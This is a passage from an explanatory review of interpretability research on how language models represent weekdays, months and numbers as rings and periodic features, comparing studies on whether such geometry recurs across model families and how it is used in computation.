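Engels and colleagues found rings in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B without specifying in advance which concepts to look for. They started from sparse autoencoders, whose training penalises using many directions at once. An autoencoder could rebuild a ring from two perpendicular directions, but it would need both for almost every input. It incurs a smaller penalty by learning many directions spread around the ring and using only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions are then nearly parallel, so grouping directions by cosine similarity should collect the whole ring into one cluster.

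They sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone, and inspected about 500 of the clouds of points by eye. One showed the weekdays in order around a ring, and another showed the months. They found both rings in Mistral 7B with the same method. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the feature was active. The full shape is therefore more like a cone. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which relates such shapes to correlations in text, shows that the ring of months also rises and falls in a third dimension.

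Engels and colleagues plotted whichever components looked most circular, which favours rings. The calendar order is still unlikely to be luck, since seven days can go around a ring in 360 different orders and twelve months in almost 20 million. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim later checked the order without choosing a plane, in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the shortest round trip through the average activations for the seven days follows calendar order.

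### Editing a model's position on the ring

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right. To test whether the answers depend on the ring, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to another place on it:

1. They collected activations at the starting day's token and kept the five principal components with the highest variance.
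2. They fitted a linear probe $P$ from these five numbers to the point $c(\alpha)=(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$, where $\alpha$ is the day's number.
3. They replaced the activation with one that had the ring position of a different day, $\alpha'$, and was otherwise equal to the average over all prompts.
4. They measured how far the model's output scores moved from the original answer towards the new one.

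If $W$ holds the five component directions, $\bar h$ is the average activation and $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, the edited activation is

$$h^*=\bar h+W^\top P^+\big(c(\alpha')-PW\bar h\big)$$

Setting everything else to its average erases any other copy of the day's identity at that position. If the answer still changes as predicted, the two ring coordinates were enough to specify the day.

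They ran 294 of these edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both models, editing the ring had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

A probe fitted to only seven days is weak evidence of a circle by itself, but principal component analysis also shows a circle in the top two components at many layers of both models. The plane from the autoencoder search also worked for editing. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it moved the difference in output scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe (lower is better). When Engels and colleagues reused the plane and the probe in layer 6, the plane gave −2.32, while the probe had almost no effect.

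### Scoring competing shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replaced visual inspection with a score. Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), starts from a hypothesis about the shape, written as a distance $d$ between any two labels. For dates, the label $y$ runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. If the shape is a circle of radius 1, the distance is the length of the chord between two dates:

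$$d(y_i,y_j)=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=|y_i-y_j|$$

On a circle of radius 1, New Year's Eve and New Year's Day are almost 0 apart, and 1 January and 2 July are almost 2 apart, which is the diameter. If the shape is a line, the distance is $\delta$, so New Year's Eve and New Year's Day are at opposite ends.

SMDS computes ideal coordinates that have these distances, then uses regression to find a linear map $W$ from the activations $x$ to the coordinates. The score is the mismatch on examples left out of the fit, called the stress:

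$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d(y_i,y_j)^2}$$

Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, so higher is better. They repeated the fit for seven shapes and selected the one with the best score: a line, a half circle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, or equidistant clusters. Because the dates cover the whole year and the score uses held-out examples, the fit can't succeed automatically the way it can with seven weekdays.

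These experiments did not test the names of weekdays or months. A typical prompt describes three people who each took a bus on a different date, then asks who took it first. The activations come from the prompt's last token and are labeled with the correct person's date. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama (3B, 8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, plus base versions of the three smallest. The table shows the winners over 500 resamplings of the data. The resampling excluded the 70B model because it would have taken too much compute.

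| Label and question | Winning shape | Exceptions and problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date: who was first? | Circle | Half circle often close behind |
| Date: who did it in spring? | Clusters | None |
| Date: who did it in a warm month? | No winner | Six of the seven shapes tie |
| Duration of an event | Logarithmic line | The durations were themselves spaced logarithmically |
| Frequency of an event | Logarithmic line | Same problem |
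| Historical event, 1900–2000 | Half circle | Circle in base Llama 3.2 3B and base Gemma 2 2B, with poor fits |
| Clock time: who was last? | Circle | Barely better than shuffled labels in some models |
| Clock time: who did it in the morning? | Clusters | None |

A circle scored highest for dates in all seven models, which is the best evidence that a calendar ring recurs across model families. On most tasks, the highest-scoring shape was also the same in the 70B model as in the smaller models of its family. But some margins are small. For dates in Qwen2.5 3B, the circle scored 2.86 and the half circle 2.74. In ordinary cross-validation, the top shape was usually not significantly better than the runner-up, so Tiblias and colleagues used the 500 resamplings to separate them. Resampling the same prompts many times can make a small gap look certain without making it larger.

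The score cannot distinguish between shapes when a question has only two answers, such as warm or cold, because almost any shape can place two groups the right distance apart. For clock times, SMDS found a clear circle at the token that states the time but no good structure at the end of the prompt, where a circle scored best of seven shapes that all fit poorly. Shuffling the labels at that position lowered the score by only 0.07 for Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 2.08 for dates.

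The shape also depends on the question. In the same model, the same dates form a circle when the question is about order and clusters when it is about seasons. Two models could therefore appear to represent the year with different shapes just because researchers used different prompts or read different tokens.

Qwen and Gemma also had well-formed date circles, but only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered more accurately than chance. In at least one of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, the date subspace affects the answer. Adding noise to it reduced accuracy even when it had only two dimensions, while adding the same noise to a random subspace had no detectable effect until that subspace reached about 100 dimensions.

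### A direct comparison across six families

Tiblias and colleagues compare models by which shape fits each one best, while Hu, Niu and Varma compare activations directly in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They used debiased CKA on 23 base models from six families (Qwen2.5, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Pythia), with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they placed about 300 words in the same sentence templates. In another, they took 40 words and compared each word's activations across 100 Wikipedia passages. At matching relative depths, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most of the pairs shown, apart from a modest drop near the final layers. Scrambling the context lowered the agreement.

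This shows that models from different developers arrange words in similar ways, but it is weak evidence about the calendar rings. The words were a general sample of vocabulary, and two models could score high over hundreds of words even if their month rings were completely different. The 23 models also aren't all independent, because Mistral AI made the three Ministral 3 models by pruning and distilling a larger Mistral model, from which they inherit part of their geometry.

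### Is the weekday ring continuous?

If a ring is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about this, partly because they studied different stages of the computation.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They took the activation at the last token before the model's answer, in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each answer, which gave seven points for weekdays, and joined the points with a smooth closed curve. They then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they used straight-line distances between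 the activations instead, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The high weekday correlation is partly expected, because any two loops with the same order and fairly even gaps have similar distances along them.

In their main experiment, they steered the model by replacing its activation with 50 successive points along the curve. On the path from Tuesday to Friday, for example, the model's most likely answer moved smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday. When they moved in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". For weekdays, the outputs' total deviation from those the model produces without steering was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

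They also ran the search in the other direction, choosing a smooth path of output probabilities and looking for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the original weekday curve fairly closely ($R^2=0.77$, compared with 0.42 for a straight line). This is good evidence that the curve describes how late activations control the answer.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekday ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", steered the activation at the weekday token in layer 2, and measured the effect much later, at the full stop. Earlier work found that normal activations often sit on plateaus, where a small change has little effect on later layers. A continuous ring should be about equally sensitive to small changes everywhere, whereas a ring of seven states should have seven plateaus.

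They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day. In Mistral 7B, later layers were 6.7 times as sensitive to movement along the ring at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 3.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In the two larger models, the low-sensitivity regions also extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. GPT-2 XL showed no such effect for movement in other directions, so it supports their account much more weakly.

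They then looked for natural inputs that might occupy the gaps in Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very late on Monday" move towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the movement with 22 clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a separate early–late direction shifted it by one to two hours.
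- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not place the activation between the two days. It stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations from 32,799 web excerpts did seem to fill the gaps at first. But the preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together. After subtracting that common shift, the typical spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

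### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of layer and token explains much of the disagreement. In layer 28, at the position where the answer appears, few layers remain to transform the activation, so a point between two answers can translate fairly directly into a mixture of their probabilities. In layer 2, many layers follow, and they can move a point towards the nearest day or amplify a small difference between two points. The late ring also contains answers, while the early ring contains the days mentioned in the text.

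Gupta and colleagues tested this by repeating their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token in layer 2 still produced steps, while steering the answer position in layer 28 produced a smooth change. Since both results appeared with the same questions, the prompts cannot be the whole explanation, though they could still affect the size of the steps. Weekday names receive about 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position in the arithmetic questions, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences. Gupta and colleagues avoided the arithmetic questions in their main experiment because forcing the model to name a day might itself make the representation discrete.

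The two results are compatible if the model stores seven days in early layers and can express mixtures of answers in late ones. But the case for seven states isn't conclusive. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity hasn't been proven to indicate a normal activation, and that the scores of weekday words account for part of the pattern. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colours might behave differently.

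The dispute affects how much researchers can learn by comparing the weekday ring between models. They could compare hundreds of points around the ring if time of day fills the gaps between the days, but only seven if it doesn't.

### A ring can be present without doing the calculation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months with the same mechanism that it uses for ordinary addition, rather than by rotating around a ring. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

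They located the calculation by training small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number of months worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swaps of the starting month worked far less often, and swaps of the answer worked almost perfectly. The model therefore combines the two inputs in that feedforward part. Yet probes at the same token did not reliably detect a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

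To see what the model had computed, Feucht and colleagues took its activation from "six months after August" and inserted it into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to output 14, the sum before conversion to a month. Over 60% of such transfers gave the expected sum (counting cases where the model added an extra 100), and none gave a month. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had sometimes computed the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

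They traced most of the addition to 28 of the layer's feedforward units, about 0.2% of the total. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

This doesn't contradict the earlier edits by Engels and colleagues. Moving a day around the ring in an early layer changes which day the model starts from, so the answer should change no matter how the model adds. The edits show that the ring can store the starting day, but not that the model does the addition on the ring.

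The evidence that different models use the ring in the same way is therefore partial. Editing the ring changes the answer in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so both use it to identify the starting day. GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the task. Researchers have described the calculation itself in detail only for Llama 3.1 8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may use a different mechanism.

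### How closely do the rings match geometrically?

The case for a topological match is fairly good. Several models place the days or months around a closed loop in calendar order, and a topological match doesn't require the order to agree. However, most of the evidence comes from plots or from curves that researchers had already chosen to close, and none of these studies uses persistent homology to test for a loop. If the weekdays are seven isolated states, the loop is a property of their arrangement rather than of a continuous set of activations.

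SMDS provides the best evidence for a linear match between models. If two models' date activations both map linearly onto the same circle, the parts of their representations that map onto it must approximately match each other. But the linear map can undo stretching and discard dimensions in which the models differ, such as the undulation in the month ring.

None of these studies shows that calendar rings have the same shape in different models, because none compares two models' rings using RSA, CKA or Procrustes distance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps between neighbouring days range from 44° to 60°, whereas a regular ring would have gaps of about 51°. It is unknown whether other models have the same irregularities. Month rings would be better than weekday rings for a Procrustes comparison, because shuffling tests have far more power with twelve values than with seven.

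## Do different models represent numbers the same way?

Almost every language model that researchers have examined shows the same periodic patterns in its representation of numbers, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. But models with the same patterns can differ in how easily the last digit can be read from their representations, and in whether they use the patterns to calculate.

Numbers allow a much stronger test of recurrence than weekdays do, because many models have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. This gives a thousand points to compare across models instead of seven.

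### A number on several circles at once

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear function of

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that it goes around once every $T$ integers. The plain $a$ adds a straight line. A circle combined with a steady climb is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix. The number 37 has these positions:

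| Period | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Position | Numbers at the same point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 17, 27, 47, … |
| 100 | 37 | 133° | (−0.68, 0.73) | 137, 237, 337, … |

The period-10 circle identifies the last digit, but 37 and 38 are only 36° apart on it. They are 72° apart on the period-5 circle and at opposite ends of the period-2 "circle", which is one-dimensional because it has only two points. The shorter periods therefore help separate neighbouring numbers, while the period-100 circle and the straight line give the approximate size.

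Adding a number rotates the point around the circle. For example, adding 25 to 37 moves it two and a half times around the period-10 circle, from 252° to 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add this way, using an algorithm that earlier researchers had found in small networks trained only on modular addition. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on ordinary sums in Llama 3.1 8B, and the probes showed similar patterns when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays.

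### Finding the circles with a Fourier transform

A token's embedding is the vector that the model looks up for it before the first layer. If we stack the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on as rows, each column becomes a sequence with one entry per integer. A Fourier transform compares these sequences with cosine and sine waves of many periods. The power at period $T$ measures how strongly the sequences follow the waves of that period:

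$$P(T)=\frac1N\left\|\sum_n\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\,e(n)\right\|^2+\frac1N\left\|\sum_n\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\,e(n)\right\|^2$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of $n$, $N$ is the number of integers, and the squared lengths sum the contributions of all columns. A wave with period $T$ has frequency $1/T$. A column that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones has all its power at period 2. A column that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so apart from a constant it is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.

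In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at four of these periods (2, 2.5, 5 and 10) in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL, and similar spikes in other pretrained models. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition until it got 99.7% of test questions right. Removing the slow waves from the outputs of the feedforward layers cut accuracy to 36%, with answers off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers, which move information between tokens, cut accuracy to 78%, with answers off by less than 6. The slow waves therefore supply the approximate size of the answer, and the fast ones correct its last digit.

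The waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same addition problems from random weights, no spikes appeared and accuracy stopped at 94%. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but it reached 100% with all five random seeds when it was given frozen embeddings from a pretrained model.

### Eight models compared directly

Similar spikes don't show how closely two models' representations match. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each model, they listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of numbers, then computed the rank correlation between two models' lists. As a control, they repeated the comparison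 with 1,000 random tokens that all eight vocabularies share.

The numbers scored higher than the random tokens for every pair of models. Scores were high both within and between model families, although some models, especially the Phi models, matched the others less well.

Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model by strength, and all eight models had the same top 63. Two random sets of 63 from the 500 available frequencies would share only about eight. However, they chose 63 after seeing the results, because it was the longest list that gave perfect agreement. The Phi models share these frequencies despite their lower RSA scores, so having the same strongest frequencies doesn't guarantee the same distances between numbers.

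Both results could partly reflect the numbers' size rather than circles. If every model places small numbers near each other and far from large ones, RSA scores will be high even if the circles differ. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) suggests this effect is large. In the hidden states it examined, the logarithm of a number's size explained 55–63% of the variation in the distances between numbers, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. Embeddings that change gradually with size also have strong low-frequency components, which could account for some of the 63 shared frequencies. The random tokens don't control for this, because they have no size or natural order. A stricter comparison would remove the effect of size before computing RSA.

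### A model without the usual waves

The comparison also excluded models above 30 billion parameters, one of which is the clearest known exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover each integer's value from its embedding in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier can't learn to recognise a number left out of its training data. Their probe instead assigns every integer a fixed code made of sines and cosines, then learns a linear match between embeddings and codes, so it can identify numbers it was not trained on.

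This probe was nearly perfect on most of the models and beat linear, logarithmic and binary versions. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings had little of the usual wave pattern. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can evidently do accurate arithmetic without a strong wave pattern in its number embeddings, although it might still form the pattern in later layers.

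In a small experiment on one model, Llama 3 1B, the waves did affect performance. The probe decoded four numbers incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999), so Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these numbers to fit the pattern of the rest. Errors on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

### The same spikes, with and without readable digits

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. The spikes appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

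To see whether the spikes mean the same thing everywhere, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, adjusts accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

The score, multiplied by 100, is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. For remainders modulo 10, which are last digits, the transformer scored 85, equivalent to about 87% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network whose memory updates are linear, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, was at chance, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The raw token counts were also at chance.

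Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence and the linearly separable remainders geometric convergence. But the test for geometric convergence does not show that two models share the same shape, because ten well-separated clusters get a perfect score of 100 whether or not they form a ring.

### Why a spike is not enough

Sort the numbers into $T$ classes by remainder, so that for $T=10$ one class contains 7, 17, 27 and so on. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class $C_r$, and $\mu$ the average over all $N$ numbers. Two matrices describe how the embeddings are spread out:

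$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_r(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top,\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_r\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^\top$$

The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far apart the class averages are. The within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how widely each class spreads around its own average. A probe works well when the averages are far apart compared with the spread.

The spectrum measures only the distance between averages. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$, which belong to the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers. Fu and colleagues prove that

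$$\mathrm{tr}(S_B)=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

If $\Phi_T$ is 0, all the class averages coincide, and the probe they used, logistic regression, cannot beat chance. Their theorem covers all linear probes, which is slightly too strong. Suppose four even numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0 sorts six of the eight correctly. Perfect separation does require power at these frequencies, because perfectly separable classes always have different averages.

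The theorem's other half says that power is not sufficient, and its proof uses embeddings with a single dimension:

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod T)+B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor$$

With $T=10$, $A=1$ and the numbers 0 to 999, the number 37 is at $7+3B$. If $B=0.001$, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and a linear probe identifies every last digit. If $B=100$, the numbers lie along the line in their usual order, so the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A ten-class linear probe can cut a line into at most ten intervals, and it gives the same answer for every number in an interval. It therefore gets one number right in each uncut run of ten, and each of the nine cuts can add at most one more correct answer. At most 109 of the 1,000 answers are correct, an accuracy of 10.9%.

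The class averages are equally far apart in both cases. $S_B$ is 8.25 and $\Phi_{10}$ is 8,250 whatever the value of $B$. But the ratio of $S_B$ to $S_W$ falls from about 9,900 to about one millionth.

In a real embedding with many dimensions, how well the classes separate depends on the direction $v$ that maximizes $v^\top S_Bv/v^\top S_Wv$, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. The LSTM's largest ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's, because its periodic signal lay in directions where each class was also widely spread. This difference isn't visible in the spectrum, which sums power over all dimensions and discards its direction.

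A shared spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a feature recurs. It doesn't even establish that there is a circle, since the token counts have the same spikes, and a single value per number can't form a circle. Two models could have identical spectra without a topological, linear or shape match. Testing a probe on held-out numbers is more informative, because it shows whether both models make the same property available to later layers.

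### What in the training data makes digits readable

Fu and colleagues changed the training data or restricted the context in several ways, using the same transformer each time. In some versions, they left the text alone but blocked attention between parts of it, so that only a few numbers could interact or each token could draw on only a short window. In others, they replaced the numbers themselves. All versions had nearly the same spikes, but the probe's scores for the last digit varied widely:

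| Change | What the model can no longer learn from | κ, modulo 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing removed | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers interact | Longer sequences of numbers | 77.2 |
| 64-token windows | Distant context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers interact | Most relations between numbers | 53.0 |
| 8-token windows | All but nearby words | 51.7 |
| 4-token windows | All but the closest words | 47.4 |
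| Each number isolated from the others | All relations between numbers | 45.0 |
| 2-token windows | All but adjacent tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with runs from other documents | The link between a number and its text | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | Everything except frequency | About 0 |

Frequency alone can produce the spikes, but it doesn't make the digits readable. To make them readable, a model needs to learn how numbers relate to the surrounding words and to one another. Learning from only the words gives a partial score of 45.0, and learning from only the sequence of numbers gives 28.8. The full score requires both sources and a reasonably long context.

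These differences may matter for arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 6-digit and 9-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. But redrawing the numbers also removes whatever else a model could learn about them from the text, so the readable digits may not fully explain the faster learning.

### Architecture and optimiser

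In the main comparison, the transformer and the LSTM were also trained with different optimisers. The transformer that scored 85 was trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, and the LSTM with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When trained with AdamW, the transformer scored 72.1, still far above the LSTM.

| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
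| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | Not reported | Near 0 |

Muon helped the transformer and Gated DeltaNet but slightly hurt Mamba-2, another linear recurrent network. The three successful architectures had nearly identical spectra with both optimisers.

An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 also failed. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer's residual stream, helped. The LSTM's score rose from chance to 85 for even versus odd and to 39 for the last digit. The spread within each class also became more uniform across directions, with the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread falling from 8,569 to 1,048. Recurrence therefore did not cause the failure, although the modified LSTM still scored much lower than the transformer on last digits.

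A probe can score low even when the information is present. In the original transformer, the probe scored 63.5 for remainders modulo 5 and 85.4 for the last digit, even though the last digit determines the remainder. Merging the ten-way probe's answers into five groups would give at least 83. A five-way linear probe can't always merge digits such as 2 and 7, because they lie on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, so it also needs a clear period-5 pattern.

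### What full-sized models agree on

Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. Negative scores are worse than chance.

| Model | Lowest κ among modulo 2, 5 and 10 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 | Modulo 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 98.5 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 98.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
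| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

There is strong evidence that a readable last digit recurs across developers, architectures and a range of sizes. This agreement doesn't extend to every property of a number. Remainders modulo 3 can be read almost perfectly from Llama 3 8B but only at chance from GPT-2, and remainders modulo 7 are readable only in DeepSeek-V3. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since remainders modulo 3 are far more readable in Mamba 2.8B than in the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B.

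Probes can also recover the last digit of longer numbers. Fu and colleagues probed the last token's activation in a middle layer for numbers up to 999,999, which these tokenisers often split into two or three tokens. In the seven smaller models, scores for modulo 2, 5 and 10 were all above 97, while modulo 7 was at chance.

### How the tokeniser can decide the outcome

Fu and colleagues also found readable digits in some transformers trained from random weights on addition alone, without any text. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, both optimisers produced the same spikes and nearly perfect probes for modulo 2, 5 and 10. When numbers had up to three digits and each was a single token, the spectra varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

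They attribute the difference to how the tokeniser splits the problem. To add 123,456 and 200,700, the model has to output the last three digits of the answer as a separate token. Since 456 and 700 sum to 1,156, it outputs 156 and carries 1 to the next part. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and because these models use the same vectors for input and output, learning to produce these sums directly shapes the number embeddings. If the whole answer is a single token, the problem doesn't require remainders, and different training runs can find different solutions. In a further test of 6-digit addition, the spikes and readable digits appeared with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit tokens.

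The periods also depend on the number base. Training on base-10 addition made remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 readable, and training on base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced spikes at arbitrary frequencies and no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 each split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, so a model can solve two smaller problems and combine the answers. 16 cannot be split this way. Three bases are too few to establish this explanation.

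Similar inputs therefore partly explain why pretrained models represent numbers in similar ways. The models learn from text with numbers written in base 10, and both Kadlčík et al. and Štefánik et al. deliberately chose models that give each integer from 0 to 999 its own token.

### Similar circles, different use

Being able to read digits from a model's activations doesn't tell us how the model calculates. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses a helix to calculate by replacing a number's activation with the one their helix predicts. On addition, the replacement raised the correct answer's output score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation and 6.13 for a replacement using the same number of principal components. The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$, so it probably omits something the model uses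 for those tasks. They report similar evidence of a helix in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma 4 12B seems to work differently. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the activation that controls the answer to an arithmetic question. They trained a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts would swap the answers, then ranked its directions by how closely they matched the Fourier waves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 best-matching directions recovered about 84% of the subspace's effect. In Gemma, the best 11 recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and the full effect appeared only when all 22 were swapped together.

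The comparison is slightly uneven because 11 directions made up a larger share of Llama's subspace, which had only 16. But Juan and colleagues also steered both models directly along the waves. The intended number became the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama, while in Gemma the rate was about 5%, close to chance, at every layer and position they tried. Gemma's late layers arrange answers in a visible ring by last digit, but steering along such rings does not control its output.

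## Why would separately trained models arrive at the same shape?

The simplest explanation is that the models learn from similar text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the month ring to a regularity in how people write. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between them. They prove that in a simple kind of language model, this regularity forces the months' vectors into sines and cosines. Another explanation is that a hard enough task may have so few efficient solutions that separately trained networks end up with the same one.

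Both explanations could be true, but they differ on when a shape should recur and whether models that share it also compute the same way.

### From word counts to a circle

The proof concerns word embeddings of the word2vec kind, which, like GloVe, learn each word's vector only from which words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ appear within the same short stretch of text. Karkada and colleagues collect these frequencies in a matrix with the entries

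$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they appear together twice that often.

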